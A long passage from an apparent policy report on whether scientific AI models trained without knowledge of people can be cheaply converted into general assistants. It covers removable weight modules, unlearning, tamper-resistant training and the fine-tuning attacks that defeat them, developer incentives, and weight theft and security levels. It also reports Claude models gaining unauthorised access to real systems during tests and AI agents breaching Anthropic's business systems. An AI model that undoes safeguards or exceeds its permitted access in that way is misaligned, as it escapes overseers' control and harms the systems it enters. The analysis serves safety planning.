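Relearning biology then took as much text as it did after a strict filter, so the method makes conversion no harder than filtering does. It works better than filtering, however, when some text on the subject is unlabelled, because once the reserved weights begin to specialise, that text mostly adjusts those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the weights reserved for Spanish. Even with 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. In the biology experiment, the method slowed general learning by 5–6%.

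More than half of the text in the language experiment was Spanish, so the method can apparently remove a capability learned from a large share of the training data. But the Spanish stories were translations of the English ones, so the model that lost Spanish still kept whatever the English stories had taught it about people.

Roland and colleagues put the removable weights in separate modules, one for each special subject, alongside the shared core of the network. Text on a special subject always trains that subject's module and, in their main experiment, trains the core half the time. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without it. A single run with the usual amount of compute gave them the equivalent of five differently filtered models. When they labelled only half the data, removing the modules left a model about as good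 at the withheld subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering left a model about as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

Their experiment with children's stories is closer to the problem of leaving out people. They made modules for four of 48 story topics, including deadlines. Without the deadline module, the model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through its training. For a model trained with those stories filtered out, the figure was 65%. Deadline stories presumably share a lot with other stories, including why characters act as they do, so sorting text by topic removes only part of the ability. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, and they have not tested how the modules hold up under chat training.

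A developer who uses this method might keep the module they removed. Roland and colleagues found that restoring a module to full strength returns performance on its subject to the normal level and leaves the core's performance unchanged. Each module in their 800-million-parameter model had 49 million parameters and would take up about 100 megabytes at the usual precision. A developer who kept a module for "people" could turn a scientific model into something much closer to an assistant by loading that file, without any new data or training.

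Both groups consider this a benefit, because trusted users could have the complete version. For a restricted scientific model, it means the developer has already done most of the conversion and only has to keep the complete version. Deleting the module would help, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm that no copy remained. Filtering is safer in this respect because the developer never makes a version trained on the subject.

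*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for finished mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Further training concentrates the unwanted subject in designated experts and trains the original experts to work without them. The weights that all tokens share stay frozen, so any information about people that they already contain will remain after the designated experts are removed.

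### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Removing knowledge of people from a finished model is weaker than filtering it out of the training data, because much of the knowledge tends to stay in the weights. One removal method, RMU, trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces random internal activity. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models treated with RMU started with a much higher loss on medical text than filtered models, but their loss fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

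Other removal methods are similarly vulnerable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every method it tested, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the removed knowledge. RMU does slightly better than filtering in the table above only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models they had already filtered.

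These methods are especially poorly suited to a restricted scientific model. Anyone converting the model would train it on a lot of ordinary text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that training even on text unrelated to the withheld subject quickly undid protections added after pretraining. The developer would also have had a complete model before the removal and could keep a copy, as with the modules.

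### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make removal last by rehearsing the attack. They took Meta's Llama 3 8B, scrambled its knowledge of a dangerous subject, and then repeated this cycle 750 times:

1. Simulate several attackers, each of whom fine-tunes the model on the subject for 64 steps.
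2. Measure how confident the attacked models are when they predict text on the subject.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attacks would have left the models less confident, while keeping the original model's behaviour on other text about the same.

The training minimises a weighted sum:

total = a × (confidence on the subject after an attack) + b × (loss on other text + change in internal activity on other text)

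The numbers a and b set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of an attack would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues approximated it by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

The choice of what to measure in the second step made a large difference. Training to maximize the attacked model's loss produced a model that failed badly for the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Aiming for low confidence instead eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

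On a multiple-choice exam about biosecurity, the original model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Averaged over 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which usually lasted 500 steps, the protected model's score rose to 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model protected with RMU instead. But protection against the three dangerous subjects tested lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a model meant to be good at science.

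In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and a similar one, and found that both could fail after small changes to the test, such as shuffling the fine-tuning data. They recommend that developers specify what a safeguard is supposed to withstand, as makers of safes do. One standard rating, for example, means that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim about conversion would have to specify the data, the amount of training and the skill of whoever does it.

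*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. On every model, including one protected by Tamirisa and colleagues' method, at least one attack produced seriously harmful answers while lowering the general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. But these tests measured whether models refuse requests, so they are only indirect evidence about models that lack the knowledge to answer.

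A conversion would involve far more training than most of these attacks. Training on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, in batches of half a million, takes 20,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost, because someone with that much money could train an unprotected model instead. The assumption is weaker for an advanced scientific model, since a new model might not be as good at science. The owner of the scientific model might well spend 5% of its pretraining cost to turn it into an assistant that keeps its scientific ability.

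Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the most a defence can do is make this sufficiently laborious.

### Restricting the data

Controls on data could be more effective than changes to training if the missing ability depended on data that few people had. Viral proteins come fairly close to meeting this condition. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse mainly at the removed families, and training on other viruses did not make up for the loss. The researchers consider this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on dangerous viruses, although most of the relevant sequences are already public.

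Even with proteins, fine-tuning on permitted data can restore part of the ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins on one set of tests, and 33% on a second set made up of proteins unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

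Everyday writing is much harder to control. Ten billion tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and the material is in novels, newspapers, forums and most people's email. One source can also replace another far better than one virus family can. A model trained without letters of condolence can still learn a good deal about grief from fiction, so effective restrictions would have to cover even public libraries.

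Some narrower kinds of data about people are scarcer, such as advertisers' and large platforms' private records of which messages changed what people did, and therapists' notes on what their clients said. Keeping such records away from model developers would not stop a conversion, but it might make the converted model less skilled at persuasion. No one seems to have tested how much difference it would make.

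### Vocabularies and architectures unsuited to language

A developer could also build the scientific model so that it handles ordinary language badly. The mildest version leaves everyday words out of the vocabulary, but anyone with the weights can add them back by increasing the number of parameters by a few per cent. A model that reads and writes only formal proofs or chemical structures would be a much stronger barrier, because converting it would cost about as much as training a new language model.

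That barrier would also prevent the model from doing a lot of science. The model could prove a theorem already written in formal notation, but it could not read the literature to find out which theorems mattered. It also could not interpret a laboratory notebook or explain why an experiment had failed. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained are similarly limited. They can estimate which mutations will damage a protein and help predict which parts of it touch when it folds. But they take sequences of at most 1,024 tokens and cannot suggest what to study next, so people or language models have to do the rest of the research.

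As a compromise, the model might read technical English but produce only equations, code and tables. It could then learn from papers and would lose much less of its scientific ability, but it would also learn most of the English needed to convert it into a general assistant. The restriction on its output would lie mainly in the last layer, where someone with the weights could add the missing English tokens and train them on the papers the model had already read.

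## What a cheap conversion does to the developer's incentives

Nobody is better placed to convert a restricted scientific model than the company that trained it, because it already has the weights, computers and engineers. If conversion is cheap, the model stays restricted only as long as the company chooses. If a law or an agreement between developers forbade general assistants, a developer tempted to break the rule would weigh what a converted model could earn against the cost of converting it and the likely penalty.

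### A budget for a model with 100 billion parameters

The table is for a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens of technical material. It uses Maiwald and colleagues' rate of about $20 per billion parameters per billion tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Computing cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | $20 million | about 7 months |
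| Conversion with a fixed, small amount of text | 300 million | $600 | 9 minutes |
| Conversion with 2.1% of the pretraining tokens | 210 billion | $420,000 | about 4 days |
| Conversion with 13% of the pretraining tokens | 1.3 trillion | $2.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These amounts are illustrations taken from narrower experiments. The 300 million tokens come from O'Brien and colleagues' run on biological threats, and the percentages come from Marosi and Antal's Rust model. The Rust model's 2.1% was not a share of all pretraining, so the middle estimate is too high for a single subject, but a full conversion could need more.

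The computing rate matches reported training runs fairly well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. The run took about 980,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), including restarts after crashes, compared with 870,000 by the formula. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) took around 6 million, compared with 5.2 million by the formula. Every cost in the table would be about a quarter lower at $2.95 an hour, the late-November H100 rental price given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

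### What projects have spent after pretraining

A conversion needs chat training as well as training on ordinary text, and published projects vary widely in the share of their compute they use for chat training. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning a pretrained Italian and English model into an assistant took about 4,000 of the project's 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, but V3 also learned from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had to be trained first.

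The Olmo 3 team spent much more. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100s, and the training that produced a reasoning assistant took another nine days, 19% as long. The team spent much of those nine days repeating each stage with different settings, because little theory predicts which settings will work. It later continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $450,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

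The share of computation used after pretraining seems to be rising. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes that model's performance partly to more computation after pretraining, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from a fitted law that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of larger budgets. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports an extreme case in which Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning on its programming model Composer 1.5 than had been used to pretrain the base model. A developer can probably make a basic assistant for 1 or 2% of the pretraining cost, but matching the best assistants is more expensive.

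Continued pretraining can also exceed the 13% in the budget. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes extending the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The logged continued pretraining took 1.5 million chip-hours, a quarter of the original run. The same share of the hypothetical model's pretraining would cost $5 million and take seven weeks on 1,000 chips.

### Trials, data and staff

The main training run often accounts for less than half of a project's expense. The Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million chip-hours, about four and a half times what its logged production runs used. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that generated synthetic training text. Producing the final collection took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 chip-hours, and exploratory work took the rest. At $4 per chip-hour, the project would cost about $64,000, not counting payments for the commercial model that wrote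 some of the examples.

The next table uses these ratios. The costs of data and staff are assumptions, with salaries and overheads at $400,000 a year per person.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | $0.4 million | $2.6 million | 2.1% and 13% of pretraining |
| Trials, failed runs and tests | $0.7 million | $9.1 million | 1.6 and 3.5 times the line above |
| Chat training | $0.3 million | $3.8 million | 1.6% and 19% of pretraining |
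| Data | $0.05 million | $0.5 million | assumed |
| Staff | $1 million | $6 million | 10 people for 3 months, 30 people for 6 |
| Total | $2.5 million | $22 million | |

The high total counts some work twice, since Apertus 1.5's 9 million chip-hours probably included chat training. It is also higher than the $20 million for pretraining, but that figure leaves out the pretraining run's own trials and staff.

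Those could be large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, which would make total spending 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. A conversion should need less exploration than that, because the developer can copy methods others have published. Denain and Wu make a similar point about companies that follow the leaders, although Z.ai's low share doesn't fit it.

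If 300 million tokens were enough, the computing for the main run would cost less than the team's wages for one day. The developer would still have to pay people to gather data, write tests and fix what went wrong.

### When converting pays

A developer that cares only about money gains by converting when

net earnings per month × months before detection > conversion cost + chance of punishment × penalty

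Net earnings are revenue minus the cost of running the assistant. Suppose these are $10 million a month, sales last six months before someone stops them, and the penalty is $200 million. The developer would earn $60 million before any penalty. The next table shows how high the chance of punishment can be before conversion becomes unprofitable.

| Conversion cost | Converting pays if the chance of punishment is below |
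|---|---|
| $600 | 30.0% |
| $420,000 | 29.8% |
| $2.5 million | 28.8% |
| $22 million | 19.0% |
| $60 million | 0% |

Cutting the cost from $22 million to $2.5 million noticeably affects the developer's decision, but cutting it from $2.5 million to $600 hardly does. Training methods that raise an attacker's computing cost from four cents to a dollar, or even from $600 to $60,000, therefore hardly affect the decision either. The cost also has a ceiling, because the developer could train a general model from scratch instead.

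The other quantities matter far more than the conversion cost. Doubling the penalty to $400 million halves the limits in the table. If instead detection took one month rather than six, the developer would earn only $10 million, and a $2.5 million conversion would be profitable only if the chance of punishment were below 4%. A $22 million conversion would then lose money even with no penalty. A high conversion cost can deter a developer that expects a small or brief profit, but not one that expects a large market.

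A fine also deters less when the company cannot pay it. If the developer in the original example had only $50 million left to lose, it would gain by converting even if punishment were certain, because the $60 million in earnings exceeds the $50 million loss plus the $2.5 million cost of conversion. Prison for executives would not have this weakness, and neither would losing permission to sell the scientific model, provided that business was worth something. Hubinger's doubt about whether STEM AI could do the work people want therefore matters for compliance too, because a developer with a profitable scientific business has more to lose by cheating.

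### How long a conversion takes

Conversion time is the calendar time between deciding to convert a model and having a working assistant. In the budget, continued pretraining takes four days to four weeks on 1,000 chips. With 4,000 chips, training on the 1.3 trillion tokens would take about a week.

Chat training is harder to speed up. For EngGPT2 it accounted for 0.6% of the computation but about ten of the 41 days of training, because the chips were idle for most of that time while the model generated answers or the team tested it. The Olmo team lost at least one of roughly five days of reinforcement learning to instability. A developer with its data and tests ready might therefore need three to six weeks, and an unprepared one several months. Collecting ordinary text and writing tests for an assistant may not break any rule, so a cautious developer could do both in advance.

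Renting chips could cause further delay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that chips for rent at short notice had sold out in early 2026 and that the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen almost 40% in five months. Such a shortage would hardly affect a developer that already has its own cluster.

Conversion time determines whether anyone can intervene. If inspectors visit every three months, a developer can finish a six-week conversion between visits. Rules based on total computation would probably miss it too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Pretraining the hypothetical model takes 6 × 10^24, and even the largest conversion in the budget adds less than 10^24.

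Short conversion times also reduce what a developer can gain by cheating. Suppose one developer converts its model, and its rivals notice two months after the assistant appears. If they convert their own models in six weeks, the first developer has the market to itself for three and a half months. If they had to pretrain new general models on 1,000 chips each, its lead would be about nine months. But rivals that can convert in six weeks may also do so on suspicion alone, so a false rumour could end an agreement before anyone disproved it.

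### Why the temptation lasts

A developer that decides against converting still has the weights, and it faces the same choice the next year. Its managers may change, or a company that doesn't share the founders' concern about safety may buy it. It may run short of money, and its creditors might then see the model as its most valuable asset. A rival may convert its own model first, so that obeying the rule means losing customers. Even if the chance that one of these events leads to conversion were only 10% a year, it would be 41% over five years.

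Weights can stay useful for a long time, even as better models reduce their value. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the improvements in its models came from training after pretraining. Any advance in fine-tuning methods would likewise apply to scientific models released earlier, so their weights could become easier to convert each year.

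The developer can't delete the weights, because it needs them to run the scientific model. It could let an independent organisation hold the only copy and run the model on its behalf, but then everyone would have to trust that organisation, and the developer's engineers would find it harder to improve the product.

### A comparison with uranium

A state that can enrich uranium but has no bomb is in a similar position. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel with 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. Reaching reactor grade takes well over half of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so a state with a large civilian programme has done most of that work lawfully. Negotiators pay close attention to breakout time, which is how long such a state would need to make enough material for one weapon. The 2015 agreement with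 Iran was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

A restricted scientific model resembles the reactor fuel in that pretraining takes most of the effort and the remaining step may be short, but the model is harder to control. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, whereas anyone with access to the hypothetical model's weights could copy them, about 200 gigabytes in all, onto a portable drive. Centrifuges for enrichment have few other uses, while the chips and software for a conversion are the ones a developer uses every day for science. When a state ships its enriched uranium abroad, as Iran did in 2015, other countries can confirm that it has left, but nobody can confirm that a company has deleted its last copy of a file.

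In another respect the model is easier to control than a bomb. A company that wants to make money from an assistant usually has to offer it to people, while a state can benefit from a bomb it never uses.

### The cost of selling an assistant

Running an assistant for the public costs much more than converting a model into one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a million people each request ten answers a day, and each exchange uses 1,000 tokens. If the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible for this work, the assistant needs about 5,600 chip-hours a day. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs around $8 million a year, more than three times the low estimate for the whole conversion.

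Revenue may barely cover this. If one user in twenty paid $20 a month, a million users would bring in $12 million a year. Earning the $10 million a month in the example above would take over 30 million such users, before any spending on staff or advertising. Business customers might pay more, but they would also ask where the product came from. The research group Epoch AI points out that the cost of running a model, unlike the cost of training it, doesn't fall per user as more people use it. Running costs reduce the earnings side of the inequality, but they don't keep a developer from starting, because it pays most of them only when customers arrive.

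Selling a converted model to the public is also conspicuous. Anyone could ask the supposedly scientific model about a rent dispute and publish the answer, so detection might take only days. The main complication is that the rules might allow developers to put an ordinary chat model in front of a scientific one. A developer could then present a converted model as two separate models, and users would have trouble telling the difference.

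A late arrival might also struggle to compete. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. If the gap in everyday conversation is similar, a converted model would have to beat a recent assistant that customers could download for free, and it might fail with only a little training on ordinary life. This objection assumes that other companies are still making general assistants. If the agreement had stopped them all, even a mediocre converted model might face almost no competition, and the developer would gain more from the months before detection.

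### Private use

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by never selling the converted model. It could use the model to negotiate contracts, plan lobbying, predict how regulators will react, or manage its staff. If 1,000 employees each requested 100 answers of the same length a day, the computing would cost about $80,000 a year. The model could be useful even if public assistants were better at some tasks, because it would combine some understanding of people with scientific ability that may not be available elsewhere.

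Suppose private use is worth only $2 million a month, a fifth of the earnings in the public-sale example, but stays hidden for two years. If the conversion costs $2.5 million and the penalty is still $200 million, the developer profits on average when the chance of punishment is below 23%. That chance would be close to 100% for public sale, but it could easily be below 23% for private use, because there are no customers to notice the conversion and inspectors who tested the official scientific model would learn nothing about a second copy.

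Private use is also closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, because a company using a model to influence people has reasons to train the abilities the restriction was meant to withhold. Detection would depend largely on employees willing to report what they knew, and at the staffing levels in the budget, only 10 to 30 people would have worked on the conversion.

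## Theft and leaks of the weights

Anyone who obtains the weights of a restricted scientific model can try to fine-tune the model into a general assistant, as the developer could. When the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and decide whether customers may fine-tune the model. It cannot see or stop training that someone else does on private machines with a copy of the weights.

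The US research institute RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the network's design to use it without restrictions. The computing power costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, and the design is harder to keep secret than the weights. Converting the model into a general assistant also takes text, example conversations and people who can train it, but the owner has already paid for pretraining, which would cost $20 million for a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters.

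A theft of weights is also irreversible. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice cannot get the copy back. A court that orders someone to delete the file cannot confirm that no other copy exists. The owner also cannot add new safeguards to the stolen copy, and a thief who fails to convert the model can keep the file and try again later.

### Four ways a copy gets out

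Theft by outsiders probably gives the fewest people access to a model. A government that stole valuable weights would want to keep them from its rivals, and the public might never hear of the theft.

An insider who copies the weights may also know how the developer trained the model, which could save some of the trial runs that make up much of a conversion's cost. Insiders can also work for the developer's customers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

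Accidental leaks can expose files to everyone at once. In March 2026, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak did not include the weights of the model the tool is built around.

Deliberately publishing the weights has the same effect as a theft or leak, except that the developer chooses to do it. The developer can first test how easily outsiders could convert the model into a general assistant, and can then decide not to publish. After publication, tamper resistance is the only technical protection left.

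When many people have a copy, only one of them has to pay for the conversion, because that person can upload the converted weights for everyone else. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.5% chance of converting the model and publishing the result, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

A conversion cost that deters nearly every holder may therefore still fail to keep the model restricted.

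### The leak of LLaMA in 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a download link for the models on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Copies then spread through other AI communities.

Stanford announced Alpaca, the cheap chat model described earlier, on 13 March, ten days after the leak. Its developers were academic researchers, the people Meta had meant to serve. They published their data and code at once but asked Meta before releasing any weights. Alpaca is therefore not an example of what a leak makes possible. Vicuna, which followed on 30 March, came from another academic group and cost about $300 to train. Its developers released only the differences between its weights and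 LLaMA's, so that users would need their own copy of the original. That respected Meta's terms, but anyone with a leaked copy could also use the differences to reconstruct Vicuna.

Alpaca-LoRA, which the programmer Eric Wang released within days of Alpaca, is a clearer case of building on unauthorised copies. It repeated Stanford's fine-tuning in a few hours on a single consumer graphics card. Its code loaded LLaMA from an upload on Hugging Face that did not come from Meta, so users could run or retrain it without Meta's approval.

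It is often hard to trace where a particular copy of the weights came from. In March 2023, a developer who posts as shawwn told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not 4chan. The files are the same either way, so a finished chat model contains no evidence of which copy its maker used.

The first cheap chat version therefore did not come from the leak, but after the leak Meta could no longer control who made others. Copies of the weights remained, although takedown notices removed some web pages. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it would change, given the model's "unrestrained availability" (Hawley, 2023). In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

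LLaMA had learned about people in pretraining, so it needed only chat training to become an assistant. A leaked scientific model would also need training on ordinary text, and its first useful chat version would probably take longer than ten days.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels by which attackers a developer's defences can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

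| Level | Attackers whom the defences should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 8 |

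The difference between levels 4 and 5 is mainly how much a state wants a particular model. The top states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires level 5 to stop. A model that gave its owner a large lead in science might well be a target of one of those few operations.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was impossible with existing technology and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on what the lower levels require but not on the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore better understood as organised expert judgement than as measurements.

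Later work treats level 5 as a goal not yet reached. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a national effort to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for data centres at that level.

### How well protected the weights are in 2026

The most recent public assessment puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. All three are based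 on one Financial Times story of 4 December, so they are not independent evidence. If the story is right, these companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state, and their defences against their own staff may be borderline.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision.

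AI may also make attacks easier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards during tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If AI systems become able to do the same to well-defended networks, small groups could gain abilities that only states have on RAND's scale. A developer's security level could then drop even if its defences stayed the same.

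### Incidents in 2026 that exposed no weights

In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary details, internal messages and meeting transcripts. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security.

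Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds that an unnamed US official took the intrusion as a sign that Chinese hackers might soon manage the same. That worry is reasonable for business systems, but the intrusion is weaker evidence of a risk to weights, because a developer can keep them on separate, better-guarded machines.

That month, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had found no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

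An audio recorder can capture an explanation of how a developer trains its models, though not the weights themselves, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal some of this training know-how. For a restricted scientific model, the valuable secrets would mostly concern the science training, since many projects have already published their methods for making assistants.

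*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an incident in April in which a few users in a private online group reportedly used Claude Mythos without permission. Despite the word "leaked" in its title, the report describes access to the model, not a copy of its weights. Anthropic can cut off unauthorised access to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy on someone else's.

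### What a thief would gain from converting the model

Being able to convert a restricted scientific model into a general assistant cheaply probably gives thieves little extra reason to steal it, because anyone who wants an ordinary assistant can download one legally. An assistant a few months behind the best is good enough for most everyday uses. Stealing a scientific model and teaching it about ordinary life would be slower, riskier and more expensive, and the result might be a worse assistant.

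The cost of conversion also doesn't matter to a thief who wants only the science. A laboratory that steals a model to design materials or prove theorems can use it as it is. If its staff want help putting questions to the model, they can use a downloaded chat model as an interface. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is the theft of an automated AI researcher better than any human one, because the theft would erase the American lead. Such a model might closely resemble a restricted scientific model, and a state would want it whether or not it could serve as a general assistant.

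Conversion is most plausible as a motive for theft when the thief needs one model with both superior technical ability and skill with people, because two separate models would do the job less well. For example, a company might want a system that invents a product and adapts each version to what particular buyers will accept. A government might want one that runs a weapons programme, including managing its staff and negotiating with suppliers.

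A theft is worth its cost if

larger of (value unconverted) and (value converted − conversion cost) > cost and risk of theft

The next table applies this to three imaginary thieves. The values are invented and include only what the stolen model adds beyond the models anyone can download.

| What the thief wants | Cost and risk of theft | Value unconverted | Value converted | Theft pays if conversion costs |
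|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary assistant | $20 million | $0 | $1 million | never pays |
| The science | $20 million | $500 million | $520 million | any amount |
| Both in one model | $20 million | $10 million | $40 million | less than $20 million |

The cost of conversion matters only to a thief who wants scientific ability and knowledge of people in one model. The developer's budget for conversion came to between $2.5 million and $22 million, so for this thief the theft is worthwhile at the low estimate but not at the high one. A thief might pay more than the developer because it lacks the developer's software and staff, or less if it accepts a rougher assistant. There are probably few such thieves, because the unconverted model must be worth too little to justify the theft, and adding knowledge of people must make it worth much more.

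Cheap conversion matters more after the theft. In the example, the thief who wanted the science would gain another $20 million by converting the model, so it would convert the model if doing so cost less than that. A state could steal a model for its chemistry and later use it to plan a propaganda campaign, even though it would not have stolen the model for that. People who download a leaked model need no motive for theft, and some may convert it out of curiosity. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stolen or leaked model will continue to lack knowledge of people, even if that lack makes the model safer while the developer controls it.

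### Which restricted models need the same protection as a general model

If a restricted scientific model already reads technical English and its science is well ahead of any downloadable model's, it needs the same protection as a general model with equal technical ability. The thieves who most want its science are likely to be states. Level 3 defences do not reliably stop states, which could probably also afford to convert the model into a general assistant. Leaving people out of the training data is not a good reason to accept a lower security level for such a model.

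A developer can relax protection when downloadable models match the restricted model's scientific ability, because a thief could then get that ability, and usually conversational ability too, without stealing anything. An older model can also need less protection, but only if other models have caught up. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has already published, so the developer has to consider what the model could do after conversion before deciding to publish it.

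Models of proteins or formal proofs are so expensive to convert into general assistants that this possibility adds almost no need to protect their weights. The weights may still need strong protection if the models' technical abilities are dangerous in themselves.

Anything that would make a conversion easier needs the same protection as the model, and ideally separate storage. This includes a removable module that the developer trained on writing about people and kept, and a converted version that the developer made for trusted users or as an experiment.

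A restricted scientific model may be easier to protect than a public assistant. RAND assumed that leading models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. A scientific model might serve only a few research groups, so its developer could keep it in a closed facility and have the hardware limit how much data leaves each day. If 1,000 researchers each receive 100 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, the answers total about 400 megabytes. At that rate, an uncompressed copy of the hypothetical model's 200 gigabytes of weights would take 500 days to leave the facility. An assistant that gives a million people ten such answers a day sends out 40 gigabytes, so the same copy would take five days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work. The disruption, at least, should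 be smaller for a model that doesn't serve the public.
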